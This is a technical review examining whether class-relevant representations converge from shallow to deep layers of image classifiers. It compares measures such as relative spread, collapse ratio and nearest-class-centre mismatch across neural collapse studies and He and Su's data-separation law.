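# Whether Class-Relevant Concepts Merge from the Shallow to the Deep Layers of Image Classifiers

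## What the claim says and the different things it can mean

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which do simple arithmetic in a series of layers, each working on the numbers produced by the layer before it. Training adjusts the constants in that arithmetic, called weights, until the network gives the right label for most of a large set of pictures that people have labelled. Layers near the picture are called shallow, and layers near the label are called deep. In a common account, pictures of one class start far apart in the shallow layers and move closer together with each layer until they form one group near the output.

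The account is vague because "draw together" can mean at least five things. Some of these can happen in a network without the others, so an experiment that confirms one may have no bearing on the rest.

### From a picture to a series of points

Zeiler and Fergus (2013) worked with an eight-layer network in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. Its input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. The first layer has 96 filters, which are grids of weights seven pixels wide and seven high. The layer slides each filter across the image, and at each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. It then replaces negative sums with zero, keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, and evens out the contrast between filters. The output is 96 grids of 55 by 55 numbers, one per filter, each called a feature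 map. Four more layers of roughly this kind follow, and the last produces 256 feature maps of 6 by 6, or 9,216 numbers. Two further layers combine all of these numbers, and the final layer turns the result into a probability for each of 1,000 classes.

An image's activation vector at a layer is the list of numbers that the layer outputs for that image, in a fixed order. Just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, 9,216 numbers fix a point in a space of 9,216 dimensions. The distance between two points is calculated as it is on paper, by taking the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each coordinate. One image therefore becomes a series of points, one per layer, which *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020) describes as a "trajectory". The term is slightly loose because the points do not all lie in the same space. In the 2013 network, the first layer's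 vectors have 290,400 coordinates and the fifth layer's have 9,216, and distances in the two spaces have no common unit.

Researchers also have to decide which numbers go into the vector. In *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations*, Potgieter, Mouton and Davel (2025) average each feature map over all its positions, which would cut those 9,216 numbers to 256 and discard where in the image each feature appeared. In *Inference Graphs for CNN Interpretation*, Konforti, Shpigler and colleagues (2021) treat each position as a separate vector, so an image at such a layer becomes 36 points. This choice can decide the result. Konforti and colleagues saw grouping by class with whole-layer vectors in one network, but none with single-position vectors in another.

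### Who asserts the picture, and on what grounds

Konforti and colleagues call it "a plausible assumption" that the input dominates early layers while late layers relate more to the class. Others are mostly less cautious. Lyu, Pang and Wang (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network*, write that information goes from scattered in shallow layers to concentrated in deep ones. Potgieter and colleagues refer to the "well-known belief" that earlier layers learn more general patterns. Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning*, open by saying the field has known for many years that generic features such as texture come first and class-specific information later. *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026) describes a similar progression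 as an expectation for a network with six convolutional layers: edges and colour transitions, then object parts, then features that tell the classes apart.

Most of these statements are about features, the patterns that raise a layer's activations, rather than the distance between two cat pictures. *How deep is deep enough?* (Schilling, Metzner and colleagues, 2018) is among the few papers that argue for the claim about distance. The argument is that a classifier must discard whatever does not help it pick the label. If each class is a cloud of points, the classifier needs the cloud's centre but not its width. After training, the clouds should therefore get narrower from layer to layer, while the separation between them stays the same or grows.

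That argument doesn't justify the word "successive". Standard training scores a network only on its final output, so a network that did all the discarding in its last two layers could score just as well as one that did a little at every layer. Finding out which of these happens requires measurement.

Zeiler and Fergus are usually cited for this picture. Vemuri and colleagues cite them, and *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) presents its own results as confirming theirs. Zeiler and Fergus ran a trained network backwards. They picked one activation in one feature map, set every other activation in that layer to zero, and passed the result back down through the network. At each step they returned each maximum to the position it had come from, set negatives to zero, and applied the filters in flipped form. Repeating this down to the pixels gives an image of the structure that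 caused the activation. They did this for the nine strongest activations in each of a random selection of feature maps. They found corners and combinations of edge and colour in layer 2, textures such as mesh in layer 3, more class-specific things such as dog faces and birds' legs in layer 4, and whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs, in layer 5.

This is good evidence about single feature maps at their most active. It doesn't show how a map that peaks on nine dog faces responds to other dog pictures, or how the other maps in the layer respond to any of these pictures. Zeiler and Fergus point out a layer 5 map whose nine picture patches seem to have little in common, but the reconstruction shows that the map responds to grass in the background. Two pictures of the same animal, one on grass and one on snow, would presumably still differ in that map's coordinates. Dogs are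 also a complicated example because ImageNet, the image collection used to train the network, labels them by breed, so a map that responds to dogs in general responds to many classes at once.

"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" measures distances between feature vectors in one experiment. Five images were shifted, rotated and rescaled by varying degrees, and each altered copy was compared with its original at layers 1 and 7. Small alterations changed the vector dramatically in layer 1 and much less in layer 7. This is a kind of merging, but only between an image and altered copies of itself. Merging images of two different cats is harder.

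### Class means, spread and concepts

Testing the claim about distance takes a few definitions. Average the activation vectors of all images of a class at one layer, coordinate by coordinate, and the result is the class mean. Within-class spread is how far images lie from their own class mean. Between-class spread is how far the class means lie from their common average. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, write the two as covariance matrices:

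$$\Sigma_W = \operatorname{Ave}_{i,c}\left\{(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^\top\right\}, \qquad \Sigma_B = \operatorname{Ave}_{c}\left\{(\mu_c-\mu_G)(\mu_c-\mu_G)^\top\right\}$$

Here $h_{i,c}$ is the activation vector of image $i$ in class $c$, $\mu_c$ is the class mean, and $\mu_G$ is the mean over all images. Each matrix has a row and a column for every coordinate of the layer. The diagonal entries of $\Sigma_W$ are the variances around the class means along each coordinate, and the off-diagonal entries show which coordinates vary together. The trace of $\Sigma_W$, the sum of its diagonal, is the average squared distance from an image's activation vector to its class mean. The trace of $\Sigma_B$ is the average squared distance from a class mean to $\mu_G$. If the classes are equally large, the two matrices add up to the covariance of the activations over all images.

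Papyan and colleagues computed these matrices at the last hidden layer. Nothing ties the definitions to it, and *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers* (2022) gives the class means and the within-class covariance a layer index. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) then uses a single number per layer, the ratio of the two traces:

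$$R_\ell = \frac{\operatorname{Tr}\,\Sigma_W^{\ell}}{\operatorname{Tr}\,\Sigma_B^{\ell}}$$

This ratio is the relative spread. Dividing one trace by the other makes layers comparable even though their activations differ in size and number. If a layer doubles every activation, both traces grow fourfold and the ratio does not change. The ratio also stays the same if a layer copies every coordinate four times, which doubles every distance without adding information.

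A concept is a pattern that a person can recognise, such as a colour, texture, part or object, tied to a direction, region or cluster in a layer's activations. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* finds concepts as directions by training a linear classifier at each layer to separate images of one concept from other images. Accuracy rose with depth for objects but was high throughout the network for colours. The colour result is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the common view, because if deep activations can still distinguish red cars from blue ones, the activations for cars have not all merged into one point.

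### Five readings

With these terms the claim divides into five:

1. Images of one class get closer to each other in plain distance.
2. Relative spread falls.
3. Neighbour purity rises. This is the fraction of an image's nearest neighbours at a layer that share its class.
4. The class becomes linearly readable. A linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on one layer's frozen activations, gets the label right more often.
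5. Several concepts reduce to one per class.

The spread within classes can shrink relative to the spread between them without images of the same class moving closer together. For example, four images might lie on a line, with class A at 0 and 4 and class B at 2 and 6. The class means are 2 and 4. Every image is 2 away from its class mean, so the within-class spread, measured as the average squared distance, is 4. Each mean is 1 away from the centre at 3, so the between-class spread is 1. The relative spread, which is the within-class spread divided by the between-class spread, is therefore 4. If the next layer leaves class A alone and moves class B to 20 and 24, the means are 2 and 22, each 10 away from the centre at 12. The between-class spread rises to 100 and the relative spread falls to 0.04, but the two images in each class are still 4 apart.

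Suppose the next layer divides every position by 10. All distances shrink tenfold, but relative spread stays at 0.04. Someone tracking plain distance would report no change at the first step and a large merger at the second, while someone tracking relative spread would report the reverse.

The table below adds two more arrangements. In the plane, class A has points at (0,0) and (10,0), and class B has points at (0,1) and (10,1). On the interleaved line, each class forms two tight pairs, with A at 0, 1, 20 and 21 and B at 10, 11, 30 and 31. Neighbour purity here counts only each point's nearest neighbour.

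| Arrangement | Average same-class distance | Relative spread | Neighbour purity | Can one straight cut split the classes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line, at the start | 4 | 4 | 0 | No |
| Line, after class B moves | 4 | 0.04 | 1 | Yes |
| Line, after division by 10 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 1 | Yes |
| Plane | 10 | 100 | 0 | Yes |
| Interleaved line | 13.7 | 4.01 | 1 | No |

In the plane, a horizontal line at height 0.5 separates the classes without error, so a linear probe would score 100%. But every image has an image of the wrong class 1 unit away, while the only other image of its own class is 10 units away. The probe needs only one direction in which the classes differ, however slightly, whereas a neighbour count depends on distances across all directions. On the interleaved line, every image's nearest neighbour is of its own class, but no single cut separates the classes. The relative spread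 of this line is almost the same as that of the first arrangement, where every nearest neighbour is of the wrong class.

The measures mostly agree when the classes have fully collapsed. If all images of each class have the same representation and the class means differ, then same-class distance and relative spread are zero and neighbour purity is 1. A linear classifier also labels every image correctly, because choosing the nearest class mean is a linear rule. The squared distance from a point $h$ to a class mean $\mu_c$ is $\|h\|^2 - 2\mu_c\cdot h + \|\mu_c\|^2$; the first term is the same for every class, and the rest is linear in $h$. So the choice of measure matters least for a fully collapsed last layer and most for the intermediate layers, which the common picture is about.

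Concepts can stay separate even when the images of a class merge. If a layer has one coordinate for "beak" and another for "wing", and every bird picture lands on exactly (1,1), the images have merged completely, but the layer still represents the class with two concepts. Studies of concepts also differ in what they track. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (2024) counts the concepts in each layer and finds more but weaker ones early, and fewer but stronger ones late. *ConceptFlow* (2025) follows the connections between concepts in neighbouring layers and finds that they lead increasingly to high-level concepts. This is a change in the kind of concept, which could happen whether or not the number of concepts changes. Lyu and colleagues divide a picture into the parts that a layer's main feature maps pick out. They report at least five parts for a car in an early layer and typically three in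 the last pooling layer, so the parts become fewer but typically don't merge into one.

The neighbour reading has variants. *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* describes the overall change in terms of neighbours, with each image having neighbours from several classes in the first layers and images of one class lying close together in the last. *Diffusion Operator Geometry of Feedforward Representations* (2026) replaces the count of neighbours with a kind of diffusion from image to nearby image, and measures how much of it stays inside a class. Vemuri and colleagues sort each layer's vectors into as many clusters as there are classes and average the number of different classes found in a cluster. This measure ignores proportions, so a cluster with 999 cats and one dog scores the same as an even mixture of the two.

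A shallow layer with low neighbour purity can still group images by properties other than their label. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) grouped images by low-level properties, such as smooth or rough texture, and looked at their neighbours in early layers. In every model tested, more than 48% of an image's neighbours were in its own low-level group, compared with about 15% expected from a random arrangement. Two images of cats can therefore start far apart because one has a smooth texture and the other a rough one.

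Schilling and colleagues object that a linear probe requires attaching and training a new classifier at the hidden layer, so the accuracy it measures describes the altered system, not the layers below. This is too strong for a probe on frozen activations, which leaves those layers unchanged. But the score does depend on the probe as well as the layer, and on how the probe's input is prepared. *Hypernym Bias* (2025), for example, shrinks the feature maps by averaging before probing, and tries several amounts of shrinking.

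### Across depth and over training time

The claim is also ambiguous because any of the measures above can change either from layer to layer in a trained network or from epoch to epoch at a fixed layer (an epoch is one pass through the training images). The common picture is of change across layers. Neural collapse is a state reached late in training, in which the images of each class nearly coincide at the last hidden layer and the class means are evenly spaced. When Papyan and colleagues write that within-class covariance goes to zero, they mean as training progresses. This could happen at the last hidden layer regardless of how the earlier layers behave.

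Training time can also affect comparisons across depth. Zeiler and Fergus followed individual feature maps from epoch 1 to epoch 64 and found that the lower layers settled within a few epochs, while the upper ones took 40 to 50 to develop. If training stopped at epoch 10, the shallow layers would have settled but the deep ones would still be developing, so differences between them could partly reflect unfinished training.

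## Whether images draw closer to their class mean at each layer

Neural collapse is the best-documented case of images merging by class, but the original evidence for it comes from one layer, the last hidden one. Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks of three designs on seven image collections, from MNIST (handwritten digits in ten classes) to ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). They kept training after the networks labelled almost every training image correctly, a stretch they call the terminal phase. By then there are hardly any mistakes left to correct, but the loss, the number that training minimises, can still fall, so the weights keep changing. Four things happen at the last hidden layer:

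1. The spread within classes becomes negligible, so that each image's activation vector approaches its class mean.
2. The class means become equally far from their common centre, and the angles between them, seen from that centre, become equal and as wide as possible.
3. The final layer's weights for a class line up with that class's mean.
4. The network's label for an image becomes the label of the nearest class mean.

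For $C$ classes, the widest angle that can separate every pair equally has a cosine of $-1/(C-1)$. The angle is 120 degrees for three classes, about 96 for ten, and barely more than 90 for 1,000. Papyan and colleagues also proved that complete merging and even spacing together imply the matching weights and the nearest-mean rule, if the final layer is the best least-squares fit to the activations.

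To see whether images merge gradually on the way to the last hidden layer, later researchers took the same measurements further down.

### Measures that work at any layer

Papyan and colleagues' measure of merging, the collapse ratio, works at any layer $\ell$:

$$\frac{1}{C}\operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_W^{\ell}\,(\Sigma_B^{\ell})^{\dagger}\right)$$

The dagger stands for the pseudoinverse. The between-class covariance $\Sigma_B$ usually has no ordinary inverse, because $C$ class means differ in at most $C-1$ directions and a layer usually has many more coordinates than that. The pseudoinverse inverts $\Sigma_B$ along the directions in which the class means differ and is zero in all others. The collapse ratio therefore divides the variance within classes by the variance between class means along each of the main directions in which the means differ, then sums the results and divides by the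 number of classes.

The collapse ratio can differ greatly from the relative spread. In the plane from the table of arrangements above, the relative spread is 100. But the class means differ only vertically, and neither class varies vertically, so the collapse ratio is 0. A ratio of 0 indicates complete collapse, even though each image is ten times further from the other image in its class than from an image in the other class.

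The better measure depends on the question. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) points out that when a layer has many more coordinates than there are classes, a plain ratio of traces can penalise a network for variance that has no effect on the classifier. That is a good reason to ignore such variance when studying classification, but not when asking whether pictures of cats have come together.

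A simpler measure is the nearest-class-centre mismatch. At a given layer, each image gets the label of the nearest class mean, and the mismatch is the fraction of images for which this label differs from the network's final prediction, rather than from the true label. For training images late in training, the prediction and the true label are almost always the same, but for new images they often differ.

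Schilling and colleagues use a third measure, the generalized discrimination value. They first rescale every coordinate to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of ½. Then they compare average distances between images:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\left(\bar d_{\text{same class}} - \bar d_{\text{different classes}}\right)$$

Here $D$ is the number of coordinates. Randomly shuffled labels give a value of about 0, and lower values mean better separation. Schilling and colleagues give −1 for perfect separation, which is right for two equally large classes that have each shrunk to a point. With ten equally large classes, the lowest possible value is about −0.75. After the rescaling, the average squared distance between two randomly drawn images is $D/2$. If every class has shrunk to a point, the tenth of pairs that share a class are at distance 0, so the other pairs have an average squared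 distance of $0.556D$, whose square root is about $0.75\sqrt{D}$.

All three measures are relative in some way. None of them can show that images of a class get closer in plain distance.

### Spread on training images

Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, measured collapse throughout three kinds of network. The first was fully connected, so each unit received input from every unit in the previous layer, and had six hidden layers of 4,096 units. The other two were VGG11, a plain convolutional network, and ResNet18, a convolutional network with shortcuts that carry activations past some layers. The datasets were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (clothing), SVHN (digits from house numbers), and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes). Parker and colleagues trained with squared error, which penalises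 the squared difference between the network's outputs and the correct ones. They chose it partly because it produces stronger collapse than cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. They then froze the networks, passed the training images through them, and recorded each layer's activations.

In most of these networks, the collapse ratio fell roughly linearly over the shallower layers and then levelled off, but the angles between class means kept widening throughout the network. The nearest-class-centre mismatch levelled off later than the collapse ratio, and Parker and colleagues attribute this delay to the widening angles. The mismatch reached zero well before the end of the network on MNIST and SVHN, but only in the final layers on CIFAR-100. Networks with two other activation functions (the simple operation applied to each unit's sum) behaved in largely the same way.

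This only partly supports the common picture. Images of a class did move closer together relative to the other classes, but almost entirely in the shallower layers. The deeper layers mainly rearranged the class means. A plateau is also hard to reconcile with the proposed law that every layer reduces the spread by the same factor.

CIFAR-100 was an exception, as its collapse ratio did not fall significantly over training and the measurements were mostly noise. One possible cause is the pseudoinverse, which divides by the variance between class means in each direction. With 100 classes there are up to 99 such directions, and the means may barely differ in some of them, which would magnify small errors.

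Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, repeated the fully connected part of this experiment with ten random starting points for each of four datasets, again on training images. The collapse ratio fell with both depth and further training on all four, including CIFAR-100. At the last hidden layer, it fell from 1.25 to 0.004 on MNIST, from 2.85 to 0.002 on Fashion-MNIST, from 21.3 to 0.034 on CIFAR-10 and from 48.1 to 0.0013 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 figure is less certain, because the paper's text describes falls of two to three orders of magnitude and this one is more than four. But even a fall of two orders of magnitude would contradict the earlier CIFAR-100 result, so that exception probably isn't a general effect of having 100 classes.

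The same experiment suggests one way merging happens. By the end of training on CIFAR-100, 56% of the units in the last hidden layer output zero for every training image of an average class, compared with 20% before training. These units add nothing to the spread within that class, though most were still active for some other class.

The collapse ratio could in principle fall while the images stayed far apart in directions it ignores, as they do in the plane. Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues (2023), in *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse*, used a measure without this weakness, the share of a layer's total variance that lies within classes:

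$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}\,\Sigma_W^{\ell}}{\operatorname{Tr}\,\Sigma_T^{\ell}}, \qquad \Sigma_T^{\ell} = \Sigma_W^{\ell} + \Sigma_B^{\ell}$$

They count a layer as collapsed if the share is below about 0.2, equivalent to a relative spread below 0.25. They trained a fully connected network with ten hidden layers, a convolutional network with about twenty, and ResNets of 18, 34 and 50 layers on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, also with squared error. In the networks that showed collapse at the last layer, the share stayed below the threshold after some earlier layer. From there on, assigning each image to the nearest class mean was as accurate as the network itself.

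Rangamani and colleagues also tested whether the collapsed layers need training. In the ten-layer networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they fixed the weights of the top layers in an evenly spaced arrangement and trained only the layers below. Fixing layers 7 to 10, the collapsed ones, did not reduce accuracy, but fixing lower layers as well did. The layers that need training are therefore those where images of the same class have not yet merged.

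But while searching for the training settings that gave the most collapse, Rangamani and colleagues found two convolutional networks, one for CIFAR-10 and one for Fashion-MNIST, in which the within-class spread stayed high until the last layer. Collapse in intermediate layers is therefore common but doesn't always happen. It is hard to judge how common from these studies, because Rangamani and colleagues chose settings that favour collapse and Parker and colleagues chose a loss function that favours it.

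### Early, late or steady

The strongest evidence that the mismatch falls at every stage comes from *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers*, by Ben-Shaul and Dekel. They conjecture that in the terminal phase the mismatch never rises from one layer to the next, on training or test images, and that each layer's mismatch falls between the start of that phase and the end of training. To test this, they trained ResNets with cross-entropy for 350 epochs on five datasets, including STL-10, a small collection of photographs in ten classes. They measured the mismatch after each of the network's four multi-layer blocks and after the average pooling that follows.

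These are the percentages of test images, at the end of training, for which the nearest class mean and the network disagreed:

| Dataset | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | After pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 15.57 | 10.05 | 3.97 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 26.44 | 21.20 | 16.62 | 9.01 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.88 | 40.80 | 25.59 | 10.22 | 0.37 |
| STL-10 | 59.84 | 56.96 | 51.36 | 15.32 | 0.40 |
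| CIFAR-100 | 76.62 | 69.76 | 58.56 | 37.82 | 5.23 |

The conjecture about depth holds in every row if the output layer is excluded. Including it adds one exception, Fashion-MNIST, where the mismatch rises from 0.11% to 0.13%. The conjecture about training time holds less consistently. The mismatch rose in six of 30 pairs of measurements on test images, though never by much more than one percentage point.

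The rows differ in where most of the fall happens. On CIFAR-10 the fall is fairly steady, at between 10 and 15 percentage points per step. On STL-10 the first two steps together remove fewer than 9 points, and the step from block 3 to block 4 removes 36. On CIFAR-100 every step is larger than the one before. The early fall and long plateau that Parker and colleagues found do not appear here, except perhaps on MNIST.

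The last column shows the effect of average pooling, which has no weights to train and discards where in the picture a feature appeared. On CIFAR-100, pooling alone cuts the mismatch from 37.82% to 5.23%. Two pictures of the same animal in different corners can be far apart when the vector includes position, and removing position can bring them close together. Some of the merging near the output of these networks therefore comes from a fixed averaging step in their design.

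Schilling and colleagues found another pattern when they trained fully connected networks with 15 hidden layers and calculated the discrimination value at each layer on test images. On MNIST, the value fell quickly for five layers and then levelled off at about −0.4. On Fashion-MNIST, it showed no sustained fall for two layers, then fell quickly over the next five to about −0.3. On CIFAR-10, the separation between classes stayed the same or got worse for the first five layers. The value then fell over the next five, but only to about −0.1, and the classes still overlapped heavily at layer 15.

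This agrees well with Parker and colleagues on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, where their collapse ratio fell from the first layers on. The use of test images is unlikely to explain the flat start, because Schilling and colleagues found that training images follow a similar curve at somewhat lower values. The difference in network width (at most 256 units per layer against 4,096) may matter, and so may the difference in measures. The discrimination value gives every coordinate equal weight, whereas the collapse ratio uses only the directions in which the class means differ. If the first layers separate the classes more clearly along a few directions and leave the rest of the variation unchanged, the collapse ratio will fall but the discrimination value will hardly change.

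Schilling and colleagues also trained networks of 3, 7, 11 and 15 layers on CIFAR-10 and found that all four follow the same curve. The three-layer network therefore ends at a depth where the 15-layer network has not yet begun to separate the classes. The smaller networks do not squeeze the curve into fewer layers, so images merge only as far as the number of layers allows and need not form one group by the output.

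Schilling and colleagues tested whether depth alone could have this effect, regardless of training, by applying random transformations to 10,000 artificial datasets. On average, separation got slightly worse, with the discrimination value rising by about 0.01, both for linear transformations and for ones followed by a squashing function like those in some neural networks. In one exception, enlarging all coordinates tenfold before squashing them improved the value by 0.031. So the falls in the trained networks are probably mostly due to their weights, but a fixed operation can contribute.

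### Held-out images

Most of the evidence on spread comes from training images, which networks of this size can memorise. A network might place a training picture of a cat on the cat mean because it has memorised that picture, but place a new cat picture elsewhere. Parker and colleagues leave held-out images to future work.

*Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) proves an upper bound on the gap between the within-class variance of the training images and that of all images the class could produce. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training images per class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class and CIFAR-100 has 500, so, other things being equal, the bound is about three times larger for CIFAR-100. The actual gap may be much smaller than the bound.

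After pooling, the test mismatch in the table above is below 1% on four of the five datasets, but it only measures how often the nearest class mean differs from the network's label, which is often wrong on test images. At the end of training, Ben-Shaul and Dekel's network for CIFAR-100 labelled 46.69% of test images incorrectly, and its label differed from the nearest class mean on 5.23%. Even if the nearest mean was right in all of those cases, at least 41% of the test images were closest to the mean of a wrong class. The same calculation gives at least 45% for STL-10 and 18% for CIFAR-10.

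The test images may well have moved closer to a class mean with depth, but for many of them it was the mean of another class. The claim that images draw closer to their own class mean at each layer is therefore much more accurate for training images than for new ones. These networks are weak by current standards, and a network with better test accuracy would leave fewer images near the wrong mean.

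Ben-Shaul and Dekel also tried to make images merge earlier. They added a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{cross-entropy} + \eta \sum_{j=\gamma}^{k} \left\| g^{(j)}(x_i) - \mu_{c}^{(j)} \right\|_2^2$$

The added penalty is the squared distance between an image's activation vector $g^{(j)}(x_i)$ and its class mean $\mu_c^{(j)}$, summed over all layers from layer $\gamma$ to the last layer $k$. The constant $\eta$ sets its strength. The class means are computed from the current small batch of images. The penalty lowered the mismatch in almost all layers, on both training and test images. Final test accuracy rose from 54.11% to 56.65% on STL-10, from 53.31% to 54.29% on CIFAR-100, and by less than a quarter of a percentage point on the other three datasets.

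The accuracy gains are probably slightly overstated, because Ben-Shaul and Dekel used the test images to tune the penalty. On CIFAR-10, the best setting applied the penalty only from the pooling step onward, so that result has little to do with intermediate layers. But the experiment does establish that ordinary training leaves images further from their class means than necessary, and that more merging could happen in the intermediate layers without reducing accuracy.

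### Many classes and large datasets

Even at the last hidden layer, merging is often far from complete. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) notes that the deepest activations usually vary less within classes than those of intermediate layers, but do not reach exact collapse. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports, from Papyan and colleagues' results, that the ratio of within-class to between-class variance ended up at around 0.0001 on MNIST and above 1 on ImageNet. Papyan and colleagues used 600 images from each ImageNet class. A ratio above 1 means that, averaged over the directions in which the class means differ, images vary more around their own class mean than the class means vary around their centre.

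ImageNet differs from MNIST in almost every way, so the difference in their results may not come from the number of classes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 make a fairer comparison, since both have 50,000 training images of the same size. Of Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto's fully connected networks, the one trained on CIFAR-100 ended with the lower collapse ratio. This suggests that having many classes doesn't prevent merging, at least on training images and with squared error. On test images, Ben-Shaul and Dekel found a higher mismatch for CIFAR-100 at every depth, but they also used a larger network for it.

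None of these layer-by-layer studies followed ImageNet classes through a network trained on ImageNet. The fully connected networks that show the clearest patterns are very different from the networks people use for photographs. Nearly all the results come from small images in ten classes, with similar numbers of images in each, so they don't show what happens with rare classes. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) accepts that the ratio of within-class to between-class variability falls progressively across layers, but lists how depth, width and the data affect that fall as an open question.

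Schilling and colleagues come closest to a large-scale test. They measured the discrimination value in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, using pictures from Caltech-101, a different collection with different classes. In the smaller networks the value had fallen rapidly, but here it dropped sharply only at the second-last layer and then rose at the output. The network was not trained on the Caltech-101 classes, so we have little reason to expect it to group their images, and the late drop may not show that classes merge very late. The same measurement on held-out ImageNet pictures would be much more informative.

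## Whether every layer contributes an equal share

In *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, He and Su (2023) trained a range of image classifiers and found that each layer reduced the spread within classes, relative to the spread between them, by roughly the same factor. Parker and colleagues' plateau contradicts this law, which is the most exact version of the common picture because it specifies how much merging happens at each layer.

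### The formula and what it implies

He and Su's measure of separation at layer $\ell$, written $D_\ell$, is the collapse ratio without the division by the number of classes. Their law is

$$D_\ell \approx \rho^{\,\ell} D_0$$

$D_0$ is the value for the raw pixels, and the decay factor $\rho$ is a number between 0 and 1. A network with $L$ layers has $L-1$ hidden layers, so the first and last values give

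$$\rho = \left(\frac{D_{L-1}}{D_0}\right)^{1/(L-1)}$$

For example, if an eight-layer network starts at 100 and reaches 1 at its seventh hidden layer, then $\rho = 0.01^{1/7} \approx 0.518$, so each layer roughly halves the value. Any first and last values give some $\rho$, so the law is really a claim about the layers in between. This table compares it with a network that gets from 100 to 1 by subtracting the same amount at each layer:

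| Layer | Value, equal factor | Value, equal amount | Distance to class mean, equal factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pixels) | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 1 | 51.8 | 85.9 | 99.5% |
| 2 | 26.8 | 71.7 | 98.7% |
| 3 | 13.9 | 57.6 | 97.1% |
| 4 | 7.2 | 43.4 | 94.2% |
| 5 | 3.7 | 29.3 | 89.2% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 15.1 | 81.6% |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 71.1% |

If every layer multiplies the value by the same factor, layer 1 lowers it by 48 and layer 7 by less than 1. If every layer instead subtracts the same amount, about 14, the factor goes from 0.86 at layer 1 to 0.07 at layer 7. The layers' shares in He and Su's law are therefore equal only on a logarithmic scale. Ben-Shaul and Dekel's mismatch for CIFAR-10 came closer to falling by equal amounts than by an equal factor, which went from 0.77 to 0.04. This doesn't refute the law, because the mismatch is a different measure.

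Layers that reduce relative spread by the same factor can bring images closer to their class mean by very different amounts, as the last column of the table shows. The calculation treats the values as relative spread and holds the total variance of the activations constant across layers. If the relative spread is $R$, the share of the variance within classes is $R/(1+R)$. This share is 99% at the start and 98% after layer 1, so layer 1 nearly halves the relative spread but brings images only 0.5% closer to their class mean. Layer 7 reduces the relative spread by the same factor and brings them 13% closer. After a hundredfold fall in relative spread, images are still 71% as far from their class mean as at the start. If the total variance can grow, distances between images of the same class can even increase while relative spread falls, as long as the class means move apart faster.

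He and Su's own measure is even less closely related to distance, because it ignores variation in directions in which the class means do not differ. It also averages over all images, so it can fall evenly while nearest neighbours reorder abruptly, as *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* reports they do.

### Where the law holds and where it fails

He and Su tested the law mainly on fully connected networks with 4, 8 and 20 layers and 100 units in each hidden layer. They trained the networks on 1,000 Fashion-MNIST images, shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels, using three optimizers (procedures for adjusting the weights). Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) adjusts the weights after each small batch of images, SGD with momentum also carries over part of the previous adjustment, and Adam scales the adjustment separately for each weight. In all nine combinations of depth and optimizer, the correlation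 between $\log D_\ell$ and the layer number was between −0.997 and −1.000. In the 20-layer network trained with Adam, $\rho$ was 0.818, so $D$ halved about every three and a half layers and fell roughly 45-fold overall.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Over the eight values of an eight-layer network, a correlation of −0.997 is compatible with a smooth curve in which the last step reduces $\log D$ by 1.6 times as much as the first. He and Su also trained each network at several learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each adjustment during training) and kept the one that gave the clearest law, so the correlations don't show how closely a typical network follows it.

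A layer's decay factor can vary with the depth of the network. On Fashion-MNIST, the 20-layer networks ended with a higher $D$ than the eight-layer ones. With Adam, the average factor was 0.818 in the 20-layer network, so it must have been below about 0.58 in the eight-layer network for that network to end lower. Each layer of the deeper network therefore reduced $D$ by a smaller proportion on average. The depth that gave the lowest final $D$ was 6 layers on MNIST, 10 on Fashion-MNIST and 12 on CIFAR-10. Schilling and colleagues, by contrast, found that networks of different depths follow the same curve, so a layer's contribution depends on its position rather than on how many layers come after it.

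The law emerges during training, and before then $D$ can rise with depth. The shallow layers improve faster early in training, and the deep layers catch up later. In a 20-layer network, the law was clear by epoch 100, with a correlation of −0.996, but $D$ at the last hidden layer did not settle until after epoch 400. The layers can therefore contribute equal shares long before neural collapse is complete.

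He and Su also report the law in many other settings, though often less clearly:

- **Other data.** It held on CIFAR-10, with one colour channel and images of 10 by 10 pixels. It also held when five classes had 500 images each and the other five had 100, although $D$ then fell more slowly.
- **Convolutional networks.** It held approximately in AlexNet and several versions of VGG. In networks made almost entirely of convolutional layers, it needed what He and Su call a "delicate balance" of depth, filter size, pooling and image size.
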